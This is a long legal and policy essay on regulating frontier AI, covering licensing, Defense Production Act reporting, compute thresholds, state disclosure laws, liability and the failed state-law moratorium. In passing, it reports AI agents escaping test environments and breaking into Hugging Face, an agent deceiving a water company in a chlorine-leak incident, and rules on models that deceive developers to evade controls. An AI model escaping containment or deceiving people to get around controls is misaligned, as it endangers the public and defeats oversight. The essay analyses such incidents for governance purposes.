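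The three problems make it risky to regulate only the users of AI, as rules for banks or hospitals do. A dangerous capability that nobody noticed could reach people who ignore those rules, so the law has to apply while the developer still controls the model.

Events in 2026 support much of this. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Ball and Frazier (2026) report in *Kicking the Tires* that Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. OpenAI soon had a similar model. Releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal, so public safety depended on one company's decision.

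Danger can also arise before release, as it did in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute also disclosed serious failures to contain agents that summer. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for all of these incidents.

### Standards, reporting and licences

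Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks: safety standards, information for regulators and a way to enforce the standards. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, and repeat a lighter assessment after release, perhaps every three months. The results would determine how they could release it:

| Result of the assessment | Example | Consequence |
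|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that summarises scientific literature as well as a person | Close monitoring and limits on sharing the model's files |
| Severe risk, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Identity checks, banned uses and strict monitoring |
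| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably control | A system that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and possibly deletion |

Regulators would learn about models from compulsory reports, audits and legally protected whistleblowers. Enforcement could begin with voluntary certification and progress to an authority that fines companies or bans them from the market. Under licensing, the strictest option, a developer would need permission to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. The developer might also need permission to train the model. American law already regulates some dangerous work at the research stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and laboratories that hold certain pathogens must register and accept inspections.

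Anderljung and colleagues made a more cautious case for licensing than its reputation suggests. They thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023, and reserved it for activities where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. They admitted that reliable tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist. This is the proposal's main weakness, because a licence is of little use if the test behind it is unreliable. Weil's liability scheme has the same weakness.

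Two law review articles reach a similar conclusion from different starting points. Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) compares AI with public health and financial markets, where ignoring rare disasters has had serious consequences. It argues that early AI proposals focused on immediate harms, and recommends principles for "algorithmic preparedness". *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin, argues that lawmakers should regulate the technology itself as well as its separate applications. Both articles cover more than the GovAI proposal. Kolt, for instance, includes slow damage to political institutions, which is a real concern but difficult for a licensing system to address, because no laboratory test can show that a model will weaken trust in elections.

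### What American agencies can already do

An agency can regulate only if a statute gives it the power, and Congress has not created a general licensing power for AI. LawAI's memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* asks whether older statutes could support a full system for tracking and licensing chips, training and release. Its short answer is no, but several statutes could do part of the job:

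| Existing power | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training, security and test results | Designed for national defence and industrial supply |
| Export controls | Licences to send chips or unpublished model files abroad | Published software is generally exempt |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Identity checks on foreign customers of cloud computing | Needs a declared emergency that comes largely from abroad |
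| Conditions on federal contracts | Safety practices for companies that sell to the government | A company can refuse the contract |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Industry studies, and lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices | Built for consumer protection, not weapons |

Some of these powers work quickly. In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sent Nvidia a letter that required licences, effective immediately, for certain chip sales to China and Russia.

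Controlling models is harder than controlling chips. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restricted speech. The memo suggests that the government would have a better argument for restricting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because people can't read them as they read source code. This argument is not settled law. No power in the table clearly lets an official stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model to Americans.

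### How far the Defense Production Act reaches

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War effort. It lets the president put government contracts first in the queue, subsidise important industries and collect information from companies. President Biden relied on the Act in October 2023, when he ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the most powerful AI models. The reports were to cover training, the security of model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

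Critics replied that the Act concerns production, not restriction. The LawAI memo finds such arguments weak but concedes that the order was unusual. The department had mostly used its power to collect information for one-time industry surveys, whereas Biden wanted ongoing reports. The department had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* takes a broad view of such powers and lists the Act among the tools a president could use to address AI. Ball and Frazier take a narrower view, describing the information power as part of a "potpourri" of provisions that help to administer the Act, mainly by finding weak points in military supply chains. They conclude that forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting would not fit that purpose. Their argument is convincing on that point but weaker against a request for test results, which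 is much closer to the surveys the department has long conducted.

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legality of using the Act this way depended on exactly what the government demanded. According to Lawfare, by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

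### A demand for test results in court

Suppose the Commerce Department orders a developer to hand over the results of its cyberattack tests within 30 days and new results every quarter. The department cites section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" that he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Presidents have delegated this power to the department. The developer refuses and sues.

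The court would first check that the power exists and that the department used it properly. Congress renews the Act for limited periods, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so a later demand needs a later renewal. The quarterly reports are easier to challenge on procedure than the first request. A single demand to one company resembles a subpoena, but a permanent duty on every leading developer looks like a regulation, and agencies normally have to publish a draft regulation and consider comments before it binds anyone.

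Congress has widened the statute's definition of "national defense" several times, and it now includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Tests of whether a model can attack a power grid plausibly fall within that definition, though the developer would say that its chatbot has nothing to do with defence production. It is harder to show that collecting the test results helps to administer *this* Act, and the government would have a stronger case if it could name a programme under the Act that needed them.

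Until 2024, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference would have helped the department at this stage, because courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, another LawAI paper, illustrates this with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court ruled for the department because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

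In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court abolished that rule. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means and follow the agency only if its reasoning persuades them. In the AI case, the department's history of one-off surveys would count against the quarterly reports. However, Congress can still give an agency discretion explicitly, and the government would argue that it did so in Section 705, which refers to what the president deems "necessary or appropriate".

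The developer's most ambitious argument would rely on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The doctrine requires an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. AI is certainly significant, but the court has to consider the power the agency is claiming, not the importance of the industry. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, estimate that a similar reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. A request of that size probably isn't a major question, but an order to delay every release until the department approved it probably would be, and a law about defence production does not clearly authorise such an order.

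The developer could also argue that the Act is unconstitutional because it hands over Congress's power to make law. Courts ask only whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. It rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Finally, the developer could claim that the department gave poor reasons or ignored the risk to trade secrets, but careful drafting should answer that claim.

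The first request would have a good chance of surviving in court, and the demand for quarterly reports a smaller one. If the developer won, the court would cancel the demand but could not write a better rule in its place. Even if the government won, the developer might have replaced the model by then.

No court ever ruled on the department's authority. President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, and the department abandoned the detailed reporting rule it had proposed. A power based on an executive order lasts only as long as the president wants it to, which is a better reason for a new statute than any of the court doctrines.

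Trump's order of June 2026 avoids the legal problem by relying on consent. Developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that companies may feel obliged to take part anyway, because refusing could damage their reputations and attract scrutiny from security agencies. Such pressure may work, but companies can't easily challenge it in court, and the public can't easily see what the government asked for.

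### Defining a frontier model

Any statute that singles out frontier models has to define them. The usual test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Biden's order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which no model on the market had reached in 2023. Three American states have since adopted the same number, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

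A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check it afterwards with little room for dispute. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, co-written by LawAI's director, calls such thresholds imperfect but among the best available ways to identify models for further scrutiny.

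But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer from the AI company Cohere, makes both points and draws on the work of Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal with 23 others. An efficient new training method can produce a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, while a large model may be harmless.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold also becomes too high for some models and too low for others. If, for example, the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, and a developer could reach it without coming under the rules. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more companies cross the original threshold. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that Grok 3 was the first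 model past 10^26, in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. No single threshold can fix both problems, because lowering it catches more of the efficient models but also more ordinary ones, and raising it does the reverse.

Newer techniques make the problem worse. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost. Reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, and a count of training operations excludes that computing.

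California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how much a rule's scope can depend on whether it says "or" or "and". An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, which would have included models that needed less computing to perform that well. The final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. This would have protected smaller companies but narrowed the definition as computing became cheaper.

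Winter and Bullock argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the $100 million figure obsolete within months, because it spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system. The example is good, and they could also have used it against the compute threshold. DeepSeek's run must have been far below that threshold too, because 10^26 operations cost over $100 million at 2024 prices. A regulator who could change only the cost figure would still have been unable to cover the run.

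Drafters could instead define frontier models by what they can do, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until training is over, so this definition can't be used to regulate training itself. A definition based on risk is closer to the law's purpose but even harder to apply. Drafters could also define the category as models that regulators don't yet understand. American law treats chemicals this way, with extra requirements for any substance that is not on an official list of known ones. Frontier models would leave the category once officials were familiar with them, though someone would have to decide when that had happened.

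Under the capability test in the June 2026 order, officials are to set a classified benchmark for cyberattack skills, and a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". This test targets a real danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but developers can't check their own models against a classified benchmark. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the same officials set the standard and decide who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

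The most sensible design uses compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide which models are covered. Developers would know before training whether they might be covered, and regulators could exempt a large model if tests showed it was harmless. Regulators would still need to adjust the filter regularly and have a separate way to cover small models with unusual abilities.

### Principles, detailed rules and powers to update

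A law can require developers to keep serious risks low, or it can specify which tests to run and how. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a GovAI paper, compares these approaches. Detailed rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they become outdated quickly and can reduce safety work to filling in forms. Principles last longer and let developers choose better methods, but they leave companies unsure what the law requires and require more skill from the regulator. The paper recommends starting with principles under close supervision and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves.

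That order suits a field where developers still know more than officials about how to make models safe. But it also gives developers a lot of influence over what "safe" comes to mean, and an inexperienced regulator may accept whatever the largest company already does.

American agencies can change rules faster than Congress can change statutes, but the process still takes from several months to several years. Agencies normally have to publish a proposal, answer comments and wait at least 30 days before a final rule takes effect, and White House review of important rules can add several more months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause". The Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait in October 2023, after Nvidia had redesigned its chips to get round the export rules.

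In the 1990s, American export rules defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit itself became useless, and the controls did little for several years. An AI law could fail the same way if it let an agency change the limit but not the unit it is measured in.

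Suppose a licensing statute lets an agency set "technical conditions" for frontier models, and the agency uses a compute threshold for ten years. Someone then invents a powerful system that needs little compute, and the agency adds a capability test. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a court might treat the test as a major new programme that Congress never clearly approved. Congress can avoid this by stating in the statute that the agency may replace compute with another measure. The statute should also list the dangers the agency must consider, which would help the law survive a constitutional challenge and discourage officials from gradually extending it to harmless models.

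In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI accepts that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, but points out that governments use imperfect thresholds in every other field. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject thresholds altogether, but it does not justify a threshold that nobody has the power to change.

### Radical optionality

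Opponents of early regulation have some good historical examples. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping of digital audio, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter, LawAI's director, and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, take these examples seriously and propose "radical optionality", which means avoiding heavy regulation for now while rapidly building the government's ability to regulate well later.

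They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form it will take or how best to manage it. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. If all four assumptions are true, waiting for clear evidence before starting to prepare would be a mistake.

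Their programme includes confidential reports to a federal agency, independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more government testing. They also want better security against theft of model weights, higher pay for technical staff and a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. Legislators could add "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a defined event occurs, such as a model showing a particular dangerous capability. They would let Congress preempt state laws only after it had settled its own policy.

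The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on these measures. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost when so much is at stake. This goes too far, because a government with limited staff and political attention still has to choose between measures, and a low chance of success counts against any of them. Their more modest point is sound, since the programme would cost developers little and public budgets for AI oversight are tiny.

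The strategy overlaps heavily with *Frontier AI Regulation*, which also proposed starting with standards and reporting. The two differ mainly on binding safety rules. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to start designing them in 2023, whereas Winter and Bullock still opposed a strict licensing regime in April 2026. They doubt officials can predict which rules will be needed, and warn that restrictions in democracies could leave research to authoritarian states.

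Deciding when to stop waiting is difficult. Winter and Bullock accept that binding rules may become necessary if serious dangers appear, but name no trigger. A model that can attack corporate networks, or agents that escape from several developers in one summer, might reasonably count. Without a trigger set in advance, each new incident can become another reason to gather information. If-then rules would solve much of this problem, provided legislators set the trigger before companies had a particular model to defend.

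More capable officials could also abuse their powers. Winter and Bullock cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example and deliberately do not propose wider emergency powers. They would rather let officials learn about models than command companies, and, like O'Keefe and colleagues, they suggest governments should use only law-following AI. This restraint is a drawback in an emergency, when an official might need to stop a release within hours.

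### Large companies and weak agencies

Rules made in advance can protect the companies that help to write them. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the 2023 proposal, in which Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing could concentrate power in a few companies and that regulators might adopt the industry's views. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, independent experts, and a waiting period before officials could work for companies they had regulated.

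Biden's reporting rule offers ambiguous evidence on this point. OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to its basic idea, though they asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports. They may have accepted it because it was cheap and reasonable, or because it would not have threatened them. High thresholds reduce the danger for small companies, which would have nothing to report. They do less to prevent capture, because an agency that oversees five companies will depend on those five for most of its information and many of its recruits.

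Lack of money makes this dependence worse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has an annual budget of roughly $10 million according to LawAI, or $15 million according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times CAISI's budget. Companies can also pay technical staff far more than a government can.

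Third Way, a think tank, nevertheless wants mandatory vetting before release, either by a better-funded CAISI or by independent organisations supervised by the government. Private testers could hire faster and pay more. But developers might choose the most lenient tester, so the government would still need enough experts to recognise a bad test.

The order of these changes matters. If Congress required approval tomorrow from an agency that could not assess the models, the agency would either delay harmless releases or approve dangerous ones and give the public false confidence. Early access would be more manageable. Helen Toner of GovAI's board said, in comments reported by Encode, that it would have been better for the federal cybersecurity agency to have early access to Mythos, so that it could help operators of critical infrastructure prepare. CAISI already has voluntary testing agreements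 with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, and a statute could make early access compulsory for every frontier developer. Officials could then advise before a release, with far fewer staff than a licensing system would need, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

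## Where the two legal schools part, and what legislatures adopted

Supporters of liability and supporters of advance regulation would each keep the other side's tool. They disagree mostly about facts nobody has established yet, such as whether small accidents will come before a large one, and lawmakers have had to guess. American states have mainly chosen disclosure. Their frontier AI laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but give victims no new right to sue.

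| Measure | Liability | Rules in advance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Duty of reasonable care; state penalties for harm | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Fines, but no new claim for victims | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Fines, but no new claim for victims | Similar to SB 53, with some power to make rules | Governor signed it in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
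| Illinois SB 315 | Ordinary tort law | Similar to SB 53, plus independent audits | Adopted in 2026; audits had not begun by July |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Easier proof of fault and causation | None | Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Risk assessments, incident reports, official evaluations | Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 |
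| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Federal product liability claims | Almost none | Introduced in 2025; apparently no vote |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Partial immunity for developers | Disclosure, as a condition of immunity | Introduced in 2025; apparently no vote |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Ordinary tort law, but immunity for auditors | Safety frameworks, audits, emergency orders | Introduced in July 2026, since revised |

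SB 1047 came closest to combining the two approaches. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and the state attorney general could have sought penalties when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. Because he objected to the bill's scope, the veto is little evidence about the merits of either liability or advance regulation.

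The laws that followed were milder. SB 53 has no general duty of care. New York's legislature voted to prohibit releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but dropped the prohibition from the final RAISE Act after negotiations with the governor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds that, across the states, the strictest versions failed and modest ones close to what companies already did became law. The laws that passed show what companies and governors would accept, which may not be what reduces risk most.

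Europe has gone further with both tools. The abandoned liability directive would have helped victims prove that a developer's fault caused their injury. But a separate Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can now evaluate a general-purpose model and restrict its sale.

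### Who understands the risk

Liability lets developers choose their own precautions, which makes most sense if they know much more than officials. The state laws also rely on developers' knowledge, since each company writes its own safety framework. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a brief framework in general terms, even though Musk often warns about the existential risks of superintelligence. California has no realistic way to make the company disclose more.

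Illinois added independent audits, but the developer pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being undemanding, with little to stop them except the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have federal officials license the auditors. It would also let victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed the official rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The quality of the audits would therefore depend almost entirely on the licensing office.

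Auditors would apply a test similar to one used in tort law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that precautions are acceptable if they ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether a product's design is defective, but auditors would have to make it before any accident. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need these assessments, so a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers would be exempt.

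Officials could test who knows more by asking a developer to list a model's dangerous capabilities before outside experts examine it. If the experts kept finding serious dangers missing from the list, liability alone would be a poor choice. A developer might leave out a danger it knew about, but that would also be a reason for outside checks.

### Whether small accidents will give warning

Weil's punitive damages work only if smaller accidents resemble the catastrophe and leave someone able to sue. The escapes of AI systems from test environments in the summer of 2026 suggest that there will be at least some warnings before a catastrophe. In a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act cited an escape from that same week as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret. The bill responds to such near misses by requiring reports and audits, but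 it creates no new legal claim against developers.

Reporting rules can cover events that lawsuits can't. Even when no one is injured, the FRONTIER Act's "critical safety incidents" include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

The bill could still fail to cover an accident like the chlorine leak. The agent deceived the water company, not its own developer, and the 40 injuries and $50 million in losses fall below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The developer would probably have to report the leak only if officials considered it a loss of control. However, the victims could sue and their lawyers could demand the developer's records, which would uncover the failure even if the developer had not reported it.

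A few years of incident reports should show whether serious failures usually follow milder ones with the same cause. If most do, courts will have the cases Weil's method needs. A large accident involving a model with no earlier failures on record would be strong evidence against the method.

### How fast courts and agencies can act

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. No damages suit could have worked that quickly. But Bullock points out that the government was apparently caught by surprise, gave the company no due process and relied on powers that Congress had not designed for AI models.

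The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a defined emergency power. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order would expire after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. A developer that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $450 million over the 45 days of a provisional order, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

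Ordinary regulation would take longer because Congress must first pass the bill, which gives officials 180 days to write its main rules. The bill was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The proposals have since become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A White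 House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

An agency with clear authority will nearly always act before a court does. Supporters of liability can reply that the prospect of a lawsuit may deter developers even if courts are slow. If a developer delayed or cancelled a release because its lawyers or insurer objected to the risk, that would be evidence of deterrence. A binding order that took effect before a dangerous model had spread would support the case for regulation. The Fable 5 order shows that this is possible, at least for a model that runs on its developer's own computers.

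### Whether regulation leaves room for lawsuits

Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's director of US policy, told California's working group that insurance should complement tort liability, not replace it. Safe harbours protect a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and Bullock, 2025) also called them a "risky bet" while nobody knows how large the risks are or which precautions work.

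Congress has considered both options. The AI LEAD Act would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. The RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes using AI, if the developers publish information about their models.

A draft from Senate negotiators would combine a duty of care with a government power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft seems to favour the liability school, since a duty of care is the basis of negligence law, but the duty would help victims much less if only the government could enforce it. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims could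 sue under it.

Tort law is mostly state law, so federal law can also restrict liability by displacing it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act displaced state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, but kept generally applicable laws. Victims could still have sued for negligence, and a state could probably have adopted strict liability.

Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, posed a greater risk to state liability laws. It would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The displacement would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock expects courts to ask what a law does, regardless of how its drafters describe it. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect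 regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, a state law making developers strictly liable for training a dangerous model might not have survived under the draft.

Future court rulings should show whether regulation and liability compete. If judges dismiss lawsuits because a developer followed its published framework, regulation is replacing liability. If victims use the framework to prove that a developer broke its own rules, or insurers use audits to set premiums, each is making the other more effective.

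### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Congress was offering no federal rules in their place. A document from the Senate Commerce Committee, presumably by its Democratic members, argued that the measure would also reach state tort law and block even wrongful death cases, because "regulating" AI includes product liability and other common-law claims.

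Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes to end debate. But the Byrd Rule restricts what a budget bill may contain. Each provision must either change federal spending or revenue in a way that is not "merely incidental" to some other purpose, or be a necessary condition of spending. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether a provision complies, and senators normally accept her advice.

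In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, Weil (2025) argued that a national ban on state AI laws could not be a necessary condition of the $500 million the House had paired with it to update the Commerce Department's computer systems. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian rejected a minimum wage increase, which would have affected the budget far more directly.

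Senators rewrote the provision so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to receive a share of $500 million in new money from a federal broadband programme. This made Weil's objection much weaker, because Congress often attaches conditions to grants.

LawAI's *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) then examined the new text. It found that one clause let the Commerce Department take back grants from any state that broke the conditions, and that this covered all $42.45 billion already promised under the programme. A state that accepted any of the new money could therefore lose its entire broadband grant. Nationally, the money at risk was about 85 times the money on offer. Even a state that refused the new money might become subject to the conditions if the department withdrew that state's old grant for another reason and then awarded it again.

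A second memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), made the procedural case. Arnold and Bullock added that AI companies could probably enforce the moratorium themselves, by suing a state or raising it as a defence. Lawsuits by companies outside the grant agreement could hardly be a condition of the grant. They wrote that amendments could fix both problems.

*Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, by Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) of the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted LawAI's analysis and added a political argument. They argued that California could turn down its $1.9 billion broadband grant, which was under 1% of its annual budget, and keep its AI laws. Smaller conservative states could not, so the moratorium would have bound them while missing California, its main target.

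The Byrd Rule did not stop the moratorium. The Senate parliamentarian approved the rewritten text in late June. The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'* reports that, according to Senator Maria Cantwell, the parliamentarian asked for changes days later. But on 27 June the parliamentarian confirmed that the provision complied with the rule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

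The warning about money did more damage to the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, insisted that only states taking the new money could lose their old grants, which conceded LawAI's main point for those states. Cruz also made a deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and artists, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics told Blackburn that Tennessee could lose its protections through this loophole, and she withdrew from the deal.

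On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) attributes the defeat to Blackburn's reversal and to pressure from governors, attorneys general, unions, religious organisations and more than 100 advocacy groups, but does not mention LawAI.

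### The executive order on state laws

President Trump returned to the subject in an executive order on 11 December 2025. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explained that a president can't cancel state laws by order. The order instead directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list could lose broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks, an estimated $21 billion or more nationally.

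Bullock, of LawAI, thought most of the lawsuits would fail. Their main argument would be that state AI laws burden trade between states too heavily. But the Supreme Court said in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) that such laws generally stand unless they deliberately favour local businesses, and the main state AI laws do not. Bullock worried more about the threat to funding. He quoted Cochrane and Fitzhenry, who had earlier used LawAI's argument, on the smaller states' need for broadband money.

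Political support for overriding the states has since weakened. In March 2026 the White House still wanted Congress to displace state laws that imposed "undue burdens", though it would have preserved some state powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The Senate negotiators' September draft would also have overridden state laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues described in December would displace stronger state laws.

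### How much the scholars influenced

The best evidence that research influenced a law is a legislative document that cites the research, and the next best is acknowledgement from someone who drafted the law. A law's resemblance to a proposal is weak evidence, because several people may have had the same idea, and a scholar's own claim of influence is weaker still.

| Possible influence | Evidence | Grade |
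|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws on the FRONTIER Act | Trahan's summary names all three | Named in a legislative record |
| LawAI's funding analysis on the moratorium vote | Heritage researchers quoted it; Senate documents made the same argument | Merely similar |
| Bullock's call for narrower preemption on the FRONTIER Act | The bill narrowed preemption soon after he published | Merely similar |
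| LawAI's comments on California's frontier policy | LawAI was satisfied with the working group's final report | Claimed by the scholar alone |
| Adam Thierer's 2024 paper on the moratorium | Thierer says he floated the idea but wrote none of the text | Claimed by the scholar alone |

LawAI says in its report for 2025 that it became a "go-to advisor" on the moratorium and briefed congressional staff. The Heritage article partly supports this, since it shows that people in the debate read and relied on LawAI's work. But the Center for American Progress also argued that states could lose existing grants, and a Senate Commerce Committee document made the same point without crediting anyone. Any careful lawyer could have found the clause. LawAI probably made the argument clearer and easier for both parties to use, but the moratorium might well have failed without LawAI.

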